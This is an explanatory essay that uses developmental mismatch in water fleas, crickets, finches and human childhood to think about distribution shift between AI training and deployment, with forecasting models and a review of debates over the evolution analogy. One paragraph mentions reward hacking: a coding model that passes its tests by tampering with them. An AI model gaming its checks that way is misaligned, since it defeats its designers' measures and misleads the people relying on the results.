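# When Training Environments Mispredict Deployment: Lessons from the Biology of Developmental Mismatch

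## What is developmental mismatch, and what corresponds to it in an AI system?

Developmental mismatch occurs when an organism grows up to suit one environment and then has to live in another. Water fleas, for example, are freshwater crustaceans of the genus *Daphnia* that grow armour when the water smells of predators. The species *Daphnia pulex* grows "neckteeth", a swelling on the back of the head with spikes on top, as a defence against the larvae of phantom midges. According to *Predator-induced shape plasticity in Daphnia pulex*, the swelling begins to grow in the late embryo, when the animal first becomes sensitive to the smell, and the spikes follow in the early juvenile stages. *Gene up-regulation in response to predator kairomones in the water flea* reports that midge larvae have trouble catching juveniles with neckteeth. Other species grow helmets, crests or long spines.

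Building armour takes resources that the flea could have put into reproduction, so the armour is a waste if no predators come. *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (2023), by the philosophers of biology Paul Griffiths and Pierrick Bourrat, uses this example to introduce developmental mismatch, and most of the subject's vocabulary applies to it.

The smell is a *cue*, an observation that carries information about present or future conditions. It comes from chemicals that feeding predators give off, and many species grow more armour when the concentration is higher, as *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala* notes. *Plasticity* is the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. Two genetically identical water fleas can develop different heads because one grew up in water that smelled of midge.

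Most plastic responses help the organism at once. In *Predictive adaptive responses and human evolution* (2005), Gluckman, Hanson and Spencer used the term *predictive adaptive response* for a developmental change that helps at a later stage of life, provided that early cues forecast the later conditions correctly. Gluckman and Hanson (2004), in *Predictive adaptive responses*, a chapter of their book *The Fetal Matrix*, also required the change to be permanent. By these criteria neckteeth are a marginal case, because the animal needs the armour soon after it smells the midge and has neckteeth mainly in its first three juvenile stages. They are still a good first example, because the cue, the trait and the drawback are all easy to see.

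The accuracy of the flea's forecast depends on three quantities. *Cue validity* (v) is the correlation between a cue and the condition it indicates at the time the animal receives it. For the flea, this is how closely the smell tracks the number of larvae in the pond now. *Persistence* (r), which biologists also call autocorrelation, is the correlation between conditions in one period and the next. *Lag* (k) is the number of periods between receiving the cue and living with the result. A strong smell of midge is of little use to an embryo if the larvae come and go within a week and the armour takes a month to grow. Where no cue is very useful, a lineage may do better by *bet-hedging*, which means accepting a lower average result, or producing varied offspring, to avoid disaster. Cues also matter more during a *sensitive period*, a stage of development when experience has a larger effect than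 at other stages. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* gives early imprinting and adolescence as examples.

Many lasting effects of early life don't involve prediction. *Developmental plasticity* explains that a young organism facing adversity may do whatever keeps it alive and suffer for it later. *Developmental constraint* is lasting harm from a poor start, whatever the later environment, and a *silver-spoon effect* is the matching benefit of a good start. A flea that starved as a juvenile and does badly in every pond is damaged rather than mismatched, because its stunted body suits no pond. Griffiths and Bourrat also distinguish cases where an animal responds to its own bodily state. A small individual that will stay small does well to adapt its life to being small, which requires no prediction about the outside world.

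### What counts as a mismatch

Griffiths and Bourrat reduce the idea to a trait (P), the environment the organism is actually in (E_m), a reference environment (E_r) and a measure of success (f), usually biological fitness. The organism is in a state of mismatch when

f(P, E_m) < f(P, E_r)

or, in words, when the same trait does worse where the organism is than it would in the reference environment.

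The formula should measure success relative to neighbours in the same environment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a pond full of midge larvae an armoured water flea leaves 6 offspring on average and an unarmoured one leaves 3, while in a safe pond the armoured flea leaves 8 and the unarmoured one 10. The armoured flea in the safe pond is the textbook case of mismatch. If success were simply a count of offspring, though, it would count as well matched, because it leaves more offspring there than among predators, since nothing is eating it. Compared with its unarmoured neighbours, it does twice as well among predators but only four-fifths as well in the safe pond. Similarly, an AI model may score higher in a new setting merely because the new tasks are easier, so it should be compared with a model that suits the new setting.

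The choice of reference environment matters just as much. Almost any animal would do better in some imaginable environment, so an unrestricted choice would make mismatch universal. For mismatches on the evolutionary timescale, Griffiths and Bourrat use the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". This is a set of parameters that gives a weighted summary of the environments in which natural selection shaped the trait, not a particular place or date. For a single flea that has grown armour it doesn't need, the reference environment is another pond, of a kind the species has always met, where armour would have been worth having.

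That difference underlies the distinction that does most of the work when the idea moves to AI.

In *simple developmental mismatch*, the world has not changed, but cues are noisy, so even the best possible rule for acting on them produces errors at a predictable rate. With the same invented numbers, if larvae turn up nine times in ten when the water smells of midge, a flea that grows armour on smelling midge can expect 6.2 offspring, against 3.7 for one that ignores the smell. Growing armour is the best rule available given what the flea can smell, but one armoured flea in ten will still have grown it for nothing.

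In *evolutionary developmental mismatch* the link between cue and outcome has itself changed. Suppose something harmless now gives the water the same smell, so that larvae appear after it only two times in ten. Fleas still grow armour in response, because natural selection has not had time to alter the rule. Every flea is safer than before, but armoured fleas can expect 7.6 offspring where unarmoured fleas would have 8.6, and four in five of them carry useless spikes. Griffiths and Bourrat give a human example. Infants form taste preferences partly from flavours in their mother's milk. Formula lacks the taste of vegetables, and a child who learns from it to avoid that taste is poorly prepared for later food. They also note that researchers usually place the thrifty phenotype hypothesis in this category. It holds that badly nourished foetuses prepare for scarcity and later fall ill amid plenty.

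A water flea that grows useless neckteeth because of noise in its cues can look identical to one that grows them because the world has changed. The two cases differ at the population level, in how often the error occurs and in whether a different rule using the same cues would now do better.

### Training, deployment and the correspondence

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. At the start of training the numbers are random. A procedure called gradient descent then goes through the data in batches, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each number would have improved the result, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. The *training distribution* is the mix of data, tasks and rewards used in training. When the developers are satisfied, they normally stop changing the weights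 and put the model to use on real tasks, which is called *deployment*. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the data and tasks the model encounters in deployment.

*In-weight learning* is what training stores permanently in a model's weights. Language models can also adjust to information in the prompt, the text a user supplies, without changing their weights. If a prompt contains five examples of an unusual date format, the model will usually produce the sixth date in the same format. This is *in-context learning*, and it lasts only while the prompt is present. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the language models of 2024 to people with a form of amnesia that leaves old memories intact but prevents new ones, since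 the models can recall events from before the end of training but not yesterday's conversation. Many products now keep notes about a user and insert them into later prompts, but this is still in-context learning because the weights don't change.

Biologists make much the same distinction in animals. *Plasticity as a developing trait* distinguishes developmental plasticity, whose effects are durable and sometimes irreversible, from the short-term, easily reversible kind that some authors call contextual plasticity. With this distinction, most parts of developmental mismatch have a counterpart in an AI system.

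| In an organism | In an AI system | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Early cues | Training data, tasks and rewards | Developers select the data; an embryo takes what comes |
| Mature body | Fixed weights | Developers can retrain a model or replace it |
| Lifelong, reversible adjustment | In-context learning | Its effects disappear with the prompt |
| Natural selection, which shaped the rules of development | Developers' choices of design, data and training method | Developers can look ahead |
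| Adult environment | Deployment | One model serves many different users at once |

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, makes nearly the same pairings for the human brain. Byrnes matches the genome to the code that sets up training, learning within a lifetime to training itself, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained system. In this scheme, evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings before the real training begins.

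Ordinary error on familiar data is the AI counterpart of simple developmental mismatch. Some legitimate messages look just like spam, for example, so even the best possible spam filter would misfile a few, and more of the same training data would not fix this. The counterpart of evolutionary developmental mismatch occurs when developers build a system on the assumption that future data will resemble past data, and it doesn't. If a company changes suppliers and genuine invoices begin to arrive in a style that only fraudsters used before, the filter's old associations no longer hold, and a filter trained on this month's mail would do better.

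However, a flea develops its whole body from one prediction and keeps the result, while a filter judges each message separately, using the same weights, and gets most of them right. A closer match for a flea that develops from a wrong prediction would be a single model whose developers happened to train it on a small, unrepresentative sample. When the world changes, errors are more uniform across copies of a filter than across fleas. Fleas in different ponds detect different smells in the water and grow different heads, while developers train one model and copy it, so every copy has the same outdated association.

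The schema also helps distinguish mismatch from *reward hacking*, which is earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. A coding model that passes its tests by tampering with them is already failing by the designers' measure during training. It has no home environment in which tampering served the designers well, so by their measure it resembles the stunted flea more than the armoured one. Its later failure looks like a mismatch only if the training score is the measure of success.

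### Why not compare training with evolution?

Writers on AI risk more often compare AI training to human evolution. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* summarises the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that evolution optimised humans purely for reproduction, yet humans use condoms, so nobody should expect gradient descent to give AI systems the aims their trainers intended. In this analogy, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, the model to humanity, and the training data to the ancestral environment.

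Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, so gradient descent is a far more efficient way of computing the same update. But natural selection has to fit everything into about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive, which then has to grow a brain, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts billions or trillions of parameters. These figures come from Yudkowsky and Soares's own supplement, so people on both sides accept this difference, even though they disagree about what follows from it.

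The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that the analogy fails because evolution never optimised anyone's values. It optimised a learning process and a system of rewards, and each person's values then grew out of their own experience. Pope roughly weighted the evidence about how a trained system's values relate to the goals of its training, giving about 60 per cent to human learning, 4 per cent to human evolution and the rest to everything else. Pope later added that current results in machine learning deserved a good deal more weight.

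Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) raises the objection that bears most directly on mismatch. Every modern person is born without what earlier generations learned and learns from modern experience, so people were not trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Pope estimates that a brain, at a conservative two updates a second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in the twenty years of one generation, while evolution takes a single step. Pope concludes, "Humans in the ancestral and modern environments are different 'training runs'". A change in behaviour between two training runs on different data is unsurprising, and it is not an example of one trained system going wrong when its inputs change.

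This seems right, and it counts against many loose claims about Stone Age minds in modern cities. Someone who grows up and stays in one modern city may have genes suited to an older environment, but their own environment has not shifted between early life and adulthood.

The armoured flea, however, does fit the pattern that Pope says human evolution fails to provide, a single training run followed by changed inputs. One animal received the cue, grew the spikes and then lived among no predators. The formula-fed infant fits it too. Evolution explains why milk flavours shape a child's tastes, but the harmful mismatch arises within one life, between formula feeding and later meals. Pope's own account of human learning also supports this reading. Pope writes in the 2022 essay that people who leave the environment they learned in often fail to maximise reward in the new one, because they keep acting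 on values they acquired earlier. Pope's example is a button that would give a person the greatest possible reward and kill a beloved relative. Most people would not press it. This is a thought experiment about values, not a measurement, but in making it Pope grants that what a person learned early can persist when conditions change.

The objection is still right that animals go on learning, and Byrnes remarks that adults never really stop. This hardly matters for a shell or a skeleton. Later experience can't give the flea back the resources it used to grow its spikes, and *Genomics of Developmental Plasticity in Animals* notes that developmental changes to adult traits are often irreversible. But learning matters a great deal for behaviour. An animal that learned as a juvenile to fear open ground can find out as an adult that open ground is safe, and its mismatch fades with experience. A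 model with fixed weights has no such gradual recovery. In-context learning may correct the error within a minute, but the next conversation starts from the old weights again. So the body is a better guide to fixed weights than the brain is, and findings about behaviour will tend to make mismatch look more temporary than it would be in a model that nobody retrains. If developers update the weights continually, the learning animal becomes the better comparison. If they replace the model with one trained from scratch on recent data, Pope's description fits exactly, since the new model comes from a different training run.

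The developmental comparison applies more narrowly than the evolutionary one, partly because it concerns forecasts, whereas the condom argument concerns goals, and partly because it fits only changes that come from outside. Byrnes tells a story about an imaginary designer, Ev, who builds several species and returns much later to see how they are doing. Most of Ev's surprises come from outside the species, such as a cooler climate or the arrival of a new species. Occasionally a species has changed its own surroundings, as burrowing animals slowly change the soil. Humans surprise Ev most, because they keep inventing things that no earlier human could have wanted, and Byrnes expects future AI systems that invent technology to surprise their programmers in the same way. Water fleas face an outside change, since midge larvae come or stay away regardless of what the flea has grown on its head.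 The flea is therefore a fair model for a spam filter facing a new style of invoice, but a poor one for an AI system that is remaking the world it works in.

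## When does it pay to act on an early cue?

A water flea embryo that smells midges can end up with useless armour for two reasons. The smell may be a poor guide to the pond's current state, in which case cue validity (v) is low. Or the smell may be accurate but the pond will have changed by the time the spikes are ready, in which case persistence (r) is low. Sampling the water for several days helps with a noisy cue, because the errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't help if the midges are about to leave.

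Frankenhuis, Nettle and Dall (2019), in *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, distinguish these two problems and describe a field study in which only one of them arose. Berghänel and colleagues studied Assamese macaques and found that mothers' stress hormones varied with current conditions, so a foetus could in principle have used the hormones to learn about those conditions. But rainfall and food supply showed essentially no persistence over time, so the hormones could not help predict either of them in adulthood.

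Field crickets have better reason to act on an early cue. Storm and Lima exposed egg-carrying females to a predatory spider. These females' offspring defended themselves more strongly against spiders, and survived better alongside one, than the offspring of unexposed females. Nettle, Frankenhuis and Rickard (2013), in *The evolution of Predictive Adaptive Responses in human life history*, point out that both conditions probably hold here. The cue's validity is high because the mother encountered the spider directly, and the young face spiders in the same place only a few days later.

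### How quickly a forecast loses its value

Suppose that each year resembles the last with correlation r, and that the past affects next year only through this year. Then the correlation between this year and the year k years from now is r multiplied by itself k times, or r^k. Nettle, Frankenhuis and Rickard (2013), in *Supporting Information for The evolution of Predictive Adaptive Responses*, show that the predictive value of a cue received now for conditions k years later is

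v × r^k

Halving validity, v, halves the predictive value at any lag. Persistence, r, appears k times in the product, so a drop in r reduces the predictive value by a larger proportion at longer lags. A fall in r from 0.99 to 0.95 would be hard to notice from one year to the next, but over 20 years it cuts the predictive value of a perfect cue from 0.82 to 0.36.

The *correlation time*, 1/ln(1/r), is the number of periods it takes for the correlation to fall to about 37 per cent of its initial value. It is 19.5 years when r = 0.95, 9.5 years when r = 0.90, and less than a year and a half when r = 0.50. Frankenhuis and colleagues describe it as the time a system takes to "forget" its initial condition, but over a third of the correlation remains at that point. After three correlation times, about 5 per cent remains.

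A cue's value to an organism depends on the lag divided by the correlation time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the abundance of midge larvae in a pond has a correlation time of seven days. A perfect cue keeps 87 per cent of its predictive value until the armour is ready if the armour takes one day to grow, but only 1.4 per cent if it takes thirty days. The same environment can therefore be predictable for one species and not for another. Frankenhuis and colleagues note that a few months span several generations of house flies but only a brief part of an elephant's development.

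### A model of human childhood

Humans have long childhoods, so a prediction made early in life has an unusually long time to become outdated before adulthood. Many studies have nevertheless found that girls who had a low birth weight, or stress and family disruption in childhood, tend to mature and have their first child relatively early. A popular explanation is that this is a predictive adaptive response. Putting off having children is risky where adults often die young, and a harsh childhood may be a sign of high mortality in adulthood. Nettle and colleagues built a model to find out how reliable that sign would have to be to be worth acting on.

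Their model begins with a yearly level of mortality, m, from outside causes such as predators. The scale is arbitrary, so they set the long-run average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Each year's level depends on the previous year's:

m_t = r·m_(t−1) + √(1 − r²)·X

where X is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution. The square root keeps the overall spread of good and bad years the same for every value of r, so changing r alters only how slowly conditions drift. With r = 0 every year is a new lottery. With r = 0.95, around ten more bad years follow a bad one on average.

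Every year there is also a cue, q, which the model generates in much the same way:

q_t = v·m_t + √(1 − v²)·X

With v = 1 the cue matches the year's mortality exactly, and with v = 0 it is pure noise.

A girl has to suit the average of m over ages 16 to 25, the years in which women in traditional societies may start having children. Nettle and colleagues had her forecast that average from either the cue in her birth year or the average of the cues from her first five years. In both cases she developed for an adulthood exactly as harsh as her early life appeared to be. They compared her with a girl who ignores all cues and develops for the long-run average. For each combination of r and v, they simulated 2,000 lifetimes and measured the average absolute difference between the adult environment each strategy prepared for and the actual one.

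With one year of cues, the forecast beat the long-run average only when r was at least 0.96 and cue validity, v, was above 0.5. With five years of cues, v could be much lower, but r still had to be at least 0.95. At other values of r and v, a girl who used her childhood cues ended up worse matched, on average, than one who ignored them.

The one-year and five-year results differ because a cue can fail in two ways: it can be noisy, or the environment can change after it is read. If the environment stayed the same throughout early childhood, five independent readings, each with a validity of 0.6, would have a combined validity of 0.86. Averaging reduces the error from noise, but not the error from changes in the environment between the ages of 5 and 20.

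Using real information can make a forecast worse than using none, because a single year, or even five, can easily be extreme, while ten years of adult life usually include a mixture of conditions that average out near the middle. A girl who relies on cues from a terrible birth year prepares for a terrible decade, then usually gets an ordinary one. If she ignored those cues, she wouldn't prepare for anything extreme, so she would seldom be very far wrong.

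### How much weight does a cue deserve?

The forecaster in this model trusts her cue completely. She could instead adjust only partway towards what it predicts, and a simplified version of the model shows how far she should go.

Let the cue and the later condition both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the organism develop for w times the cue. A weight of 1 means full trust and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. Write ρ for the predictive value, v·r^k. The average squared error is then

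1 − 2wρ + w²

An organism that ignores the cue has an error of 1. Using the cue therefore helps only if its weight, w, is less than 2ρ. The best weight is ρ, which reduces the error to 1 − ρ².

Fully trusting a cue (w = 1) helps only if ρ exceeds 0.5. This explains both thresholds in the one-year simulations. Because r^k cannot exceed 1, v must be above 0.5 however stable the world is. Ages 16 to 25 come about 20 years after the first cue, so r^20 must be above 0.5 even for a perfect cue, which requires r to be above about 0.966. In general, fully trusting a perfect cue helps only if the lag is shorter than about 0.7 correlation times.

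This model simplifies the one used by Nettle and colleagues. It uses a single later year instead of an average over ten, and squared error instead of absolute error. These changes hardly move the break-even points, because for normally distributed quantities the average absolute error rises and falls with the square root of the average squared error. The percentages below would differ in the full model. They show the change in squared error, compared with ignoring the cue, for a perfect cue and a lag of 20 years.

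| Persistence (r) | Correlation time, in years | Best weight (ρ) | Error with full trust | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.82 | 64% lower | 67% lower |
| 0.98 | 49 | 0.67 | 34% lower | 45% lower |
| 0.96 | 24 | 0.44 | 12% higher | 20% lower |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.12 | 76% higher | 1.5% lower |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 | 98% higher | 0.01% lower |

At r = 0.96, an organism that fully trusts an early cue does 12 per cent worse than if it had ignored it, while one that gives the cue a little under half weight does 20 per cent better. Discounting a cue correctly therefore matters as much as having one.

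A cue given the best weight never does harm on average, however faint it is. The question is whether it helps enough to justify the machinery of plasticity needed to use it. At r = 0.90, an organism can save at most 1.5 per cent, and even a small burden from building and running that machinery would cancel the saving.

Nettle and colleagues tested one discounted strategy. A girl who prepared for an adulthood halfway between her early experience and the long-run average needed an r of about 0.90, down from 0.95. (For a single perfect cue, the simplified rule gives about 0.93 for half weight.) They accepted that other weightings might do better still, but argued that if r is well below 1, the best possible weight is close to zero, so no strategy gains much. The table supports this. But their main paper goes too far when it concludes that using early cues "could never be advantageous" where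 the forecaster's average error is the larger. Their own half-weight result shows that this is true only of cues taken at face value.

At correlations found in real populations, an early cue can help or hurt depending on how much weight it is given. Frankenhuis and colleagues report that Nettle and Bateson found correlations of around 0.35 between British women's socioeconomic position in childhood and adulthood. Under the simplified rule, a girl who knew her family's position perfectly and expected to keep it would make errors 30 per cent larger than if she had expected an average position. If she instead expected a position about a third of the way from the average to her family's, her errors would be 12 per cent smaller.

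Natural selection sets the weight an animal gives to an early cue, based on the cue validity and persistence of past environments, so the weight can be badly wrong if those change. A lineage that evolved with a perfect cue where r was 0.99 would settle on the best weight for those conditions, 0.82. It would still make errors a third as large as those of an organism with no cue, and these errors would be simple developmental mismatch. If r then fell to 0.90, the best weight would be 0.12, but the lineage would still use 0.82, and its error would be 47 per cent higher than if it ignored the cue. This is evolutionary developmental mismatch. It can occur even if the cue remains just as accurate about the present, which matters for AI models whose training data have aged.

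### What if the past fades more slowly?

All these figures come from an environment in which the correlation between past and present conditions decays exponentially over time. Del Giudice (2014), in *Early Stress and Human Behavioral Development*, reports that elaborations of the model lowered the yearly correlation needed for external forecasts to between 0.80 and 0.85. The objection to the original result is that it depends on the temporal structure the modellers assumed.

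In an invented example, half of the variation in hardship between children comes from their family's standing, which never changes during their lives, and half comes from harvests, which have a yearly persistence of 0.6. The overall correlation from one year to the next is then 0.8. In the original model, an r of 0.8 leaves a 20-year correlation of 0.01. Here the 20-year correlation is 0.5, because the effect of the early harvests has faded but family standing hasn't changed. The same year-to-year correlation can therefore give either a nearly worthless forecast or a fairly good one. Averaging over several years of childhood also helps more here than in the original model, because it smooths out the harvests and makes the effect of family standing clearer.

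Nettle and colleagues had mentioned such possibilities in 2013. If status determined who got resources, and families kept their status, a child's own exposure to danger could persist for decades even though the weather changed. They also cited Kuzawa's suggestion that slow swings in climate could be informative if parents shielded their children from the faster ones.

Two of the three authors later accepted the general point. Writing with Dall in 2019, they observed that models of early-life effects often assume that only the last period matters, while correlations in natural records usually follow a power law, which declines less sharply. They called for models in which earlier periods also matter. Their discussion of family wealth shows what the simpler models miss. Across countries and centuries, the correlation between parents' and children's incomes is between 0.15 and 0.65, which would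 imply that a family's advantage disappears within three to five generations. Yet grandparents' wealth helps to predict a person's wealth even after allowing for the parents', and some scholars put persistence as high as 0.70 to 0.75 over five generations. These correlations are between generations, not within a life, but they show that short-range figures can badly understate how long conditions last.

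Even so, some forecasts remain unreliable. In the measurements Frankenhuis and colleagues collect, marine conditions persist more than those on land, temperature persists more than rainfall, and animal population sizes persist more than either. But they judge the persistence of both physical conditions and population sizes to be so low that it amounts to random noise over years or decades. These conditions therefore do not persist long enough to span a human childhood. Frankenhuis and colleagues speculate that social conditions are more promising.

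Conditions can also be too persistent for plasticity to evolve. If a lineage meets the same conditions generation after generation, natural selection can favor a fixed body suited to them, which spares organisms the energy of reading cues. Early forecasting therefore needs conditions that are stable within a lifetime but differ between lifetimes. It also needs a trait that must develop early, because an organism that could delay development until just before adulthood would have a much more recent cue.

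### When one mistake is worse than the other

The comparisons so far count errors of the same size as equally bad in either direction, but errors in one direction are often worse. Nettle and colleagues accept that even a fairly inaccurate forecast could be worth acting on if the benefit of being prepared for bad conditions were large enough.

With the invented numbers for the armoured water flea, armour gains 3 offspring if larvae come and costs 2 if they don't, so it pays whenever the probability of larvae, p, satisfies

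3p > 2(1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 0.4. A smell that puts the chance of larvae at 45 per cent is reason enough to grow armour, even though the larvae will more often than not stay away. If the larvae were so deadly that an unarmoured flea left only one offspring among them instead of three, armour would gain 5 and would pay at anything above 29 per cent. Most of the armour in such a population might be useless, so a biologist who simply counted wasted spikes would get the wrong idea of how well the fleas were doing.

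A cue is useful only if it can change what an organism does. Cues don't always become more valuable when one error does more harm than the other, because that imbalance also changes what the organism should do without a cue. If larvae turned up in 60 per cent of ponds, every flea should grow armour anyway, and a smell that could only raise that probability would make no difference. A useful cue would sometimes lower the probability below 40 per cent, so that some fleas could safely go without armour.

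### Forecasting one's own body

Early hardship could also be a good guide to adult life through its effects on the body. *Why Are Childhood Family Factors Associated With Timing of Maturation?* (Rickard, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2014) distinguishes *external prediction*, in which a child's experience is evidence about her future environment, from *internal prediction*, in which it is evidence about the future state of her body. If childhood stress has left a girl more likely to fall ill or die young, she may do well to have children early even if her surroundings have since become safe, because the damage stays with her.

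Many animals adjust to their own condition in this way. Male bulb mites (*Rhizoglyphus robini*), for example, become either fighters, which can kill other mites with a specialised third pair of legs, or defenceless "scramblers" with ordinary legs. Large juveniles are more likely than small ones to become fighters.

Nettle and colleagues added internal prediction to their model with one more parameter, d. In the extended version, a girl's adult mortality risk is the average of outside conditions between ages 16 and 25, as before, plus d times the average of her cues from the first five years. When d = 0, this is the model already described. A larger d means early hardship does more lasting damage.

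Even a modest d relaxed the requirements on both r and v. With five years of cues and d above 0.5, calibrating to early life gave a better match than ignoring it at every value of r and v, even with no persistence in the outside world.

The figure of 0.5 comes from comparing the errors of two forecasts. Suppose the outside world has no persistence, and a girl's early hardship was one unit worse than average. The resulting damage makes her adult prospects worse by d units. If she ignores her childhood and prepares for the average, her forecast is off by d. If she takes her childhood at face value and prepares for one unit of hardship, her forecast is off by 1 − d. The random part of adult life affects both forecasts equally. Taking her childhood at face value is therefore better when 1 − d is less than d, which means d is more than 0.5. Any persistence in the outside world strengthens the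 case for doing so.

The same reasoning explains why the cue's validity stops mattering. In the model, the damage comes from what the child goes through, not from the mortality rate around her. Nettle and colleagues mention a child in an unsupportive home in an otherwise benign place. Her experience is almost useless for predicting the dangers outside, but it may be a very good predictor of her own future health.

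This result is strong, but it partly follows from the set-up. The girl makes her forecast from the same five years that determine the damage, which is why the authors call the high predictive value unsurprising. A d of 0.5 is also a substantial effect. In a world with no persistence, it means that early experience accounts for a third of the variation in adult prospects. Plenty of evidence from people and other animals shows that poor early conditions harm adult survival, but it doesn't establish that the harm is this large. Natural selection might also change d, for instance by favouring putting more resources into repairing the body.

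Internal prediction makes it harder to separate developmental constraints from adaptive responses, which the definitions of mismatch distinguish fairly sharply. Damage from early stress is a constraint, but maturing early in response to it may still be the best thing a girl can do. Del Giudice remarks that the adaptive and maladaptive effects of early stress may therefore be inextricably linked. If we know only that stressed girls mature early, we can't tell whether they are predicting their environment, coping with damage, or both.

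Nettle and colleagues suggest separating these possibilities by comparing adults who all live in harsh conditions. If d is close to zero, those who had harsh childhoods should do better than those who had easy ones, because they prepared for these conditions. If d is large, they should do worse, because their childhoods damaged them.

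## Do animals prepare for the adult world their early life foretold?

Nettle and colleagues suggest comparing adults who all live in harsh conditions, some after a good early life and some after a poor one. A larger test adds the same comparison among adults who all live in good conditions, which makes four groups.

If animals use early conditions to forecast adult ones, those with a poor start should do better than those with a good start when adult conditions are poor, and worse when they are good. If a poor start is only a constraint, animals that had one should do worse in both cases. *Developmental plasticity* calls this comparison the critical test between the two explanations. Statisticians call the first pattern an *interaction*, because the effect of early conditions depends on adult conditions.

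The numbers below are invented and show average offspring per animal. In the first three rows, a poor adulthood reduces every animal's offspring by 3. Preparing for the wrong adulthood reduces a forecasting animal's offspring by another 2, and a poor start reduces a constrained animal's offspring by 2.

| | Good adulthood, good start | Good adulthood, poor start | Poor adulthood, good start | Poor adulthood, poor start |
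|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting only | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Constraint only | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor start halves offspring | 10 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |

As with the water fleas, the fair comparison is between animals in the same adult conditions. Compared this way, the matched animals in the first row do best in both adult conditions.

The last two rows show why real results are hard to interpret. Malani, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing the Future*, point out that forecasting and constraint can occur together. In the third row, the gain from a correct forecast cancels the harm from a poor start, so a biologist looking for matched animals to do better than mismatched ones would find them equal and might miss the forecasting. In the fourth row, no animal forecasts, but a poor start reduces offspring by 5 in a good adulthood and by 3.5 in a poor one. This is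 also an interaction, and a careless reader could mistake it for evidence of forecasting.

Malani and colleagues also object to the usual statistical model for graded conditions such as rainfall, which multiplies early conditions by adult conditions. Among animals with the same early conditions, that model allows only a straight-line relationship between adult conditions and success. But if animals forecast, success should peak where adult conditions match early ones and fall on both sides. In their simulations, adding squared terms, which allow a curve, made forecasting easier to detect.

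### Crickets, finches and worms

Storm and Lima (2010) ran the field cricket experiment cited earlier as a case with a valid cue and a short lag. They kept egg-carrying females with wolf spiders for ten days, after feeding the spiders and covering their fangs with wax so that the mothers would survive. The young never met their mothers. Yong (2010) reports in *Crickets forewarn their offspring about predators before they're born* that, on paper carrying spider silk and droppings, these young were 27 per cent more likely to freeze than the young of unexposed mothers. In arenas with hiding places and live spiders, they hid for about twice as long and survived better.

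It's less clear how much better they survived. Yong writes that they survived for much longer, but the biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Forewarned is forearmed* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010), calls the differences small and gives a p-value of 0.025 for mortality, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in forty if the warning had no effect. Storm and Lima also exposed eggs and hatched young directly to spider cues, which had no effect, so the warning does seem to come through the mother. They also found that the young of wild females from three sites with wolf spiders were warier than those from three nearby sites without them. That field result is weaker evidence, because crickets at the spider sites may have evolved to be warier.

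The survival trials included spiders, so they measured the benefit of a correct warning but not the harm from a false one. That harm may well be small, since the forewarned crickets behaved like any others on clean paper. Their mothers' experience made them more responsive to a later cue, so a cricket that never smells a spider has little reason to waste time freezing.

Costantini, Monaghan and Metcalfe (2014), in *Prior hormetic priming is costly under environmental mismatch*, tested all four combinations of early and later conditions in zebra finches. They exposed about half of 87 birds to mild heat from about six weeks of age. At about six months, half of each group spent three hours a day at 42°C for three days. The researchers then left the birds alone and recorded deaths for up to three years, about as long as a male zebra finch typically lives in captivity.

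Early experience of heat improved survival among birds that faced heat again as adults, but shortened the lives of those that didn't (interaction p = 0.018). Birds heated at both stages survived about as well as birds that never faced any heat. This is the crossed pattern in the first row of the table, including the harm from a wrong forecast, which the cricket experiment left out. The heat itself didn't kill the birds, since 42°C is within the species' tolerance. Costantini and colleagues suspect a lasting change in physiology. In an earlier experiment, they had found that birds heated only when young lost some of their thiols, which help protect the body from oxidative damage.

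The lag here is about four and a half months, and a bird's own experience of heat is an accurate cue to the present temperature. Costantini and colleagues did not measure how well heat at six weeks predicts heat at six months in the wild. They also leave open whether the same mild heat would have worked as well on adults. If so, the finches may have a general ability to toughen up after mild stress, which biologists call *hormesis*, and early life may play no special role.

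A later experiment on the same species found that mothers' exposure to heat could harm their embryos, but found no survival benefit. *Heat‐induced maternal effects shape avian eggshell traits and embryo development and phenotype* reports that mothers' exposure to heat did not affect their embryos' survival at a high incubation temperature. At a normal temperature, the odds of dying were about three times as high for embryos whose mothers had been exposed to heat as both juveniles and adults as for those whose mothers had been exposed only as juveniles.

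Zebra finches do prepare their young in another way, by making special "heat calls" to their eggs in hot weather. *Prenatal Acoustic Signals Influence Nestling Heat Shock Protein Response to Heat* summarises earlier work in which the calls altered the chicks' growth to suit hot conditions, and the birds went on to reproduce more successfully and tolerate heat better. *Developmental plasticity* counts sound experiments on zebra finches and red squirrels among the few striking successes for forecasting. Sound is useful to experimenters because a recording can give chicks evidence about future conditions without harming them. Hunger also gives a chick evidence that food is scarce, but the lack of food can itself do damage.

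The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* provides the most direct test of the theory, because the experimenters controlled how conditions changed from one generation to the next. *Developmental plasticity* describes how Dey and colleagues alternated worms between normal oxygen and no oxygen every generation. The populations evolved to prepare their offspring for the opposite of the parents' conditions by adjusting how much glycogen, a stored form of sugar, went into the embryos. The correlation between one generation's conditions and the next's was −1, which is as useful for forecasting as a correlation of 1, provided the animal responds in the right direction.

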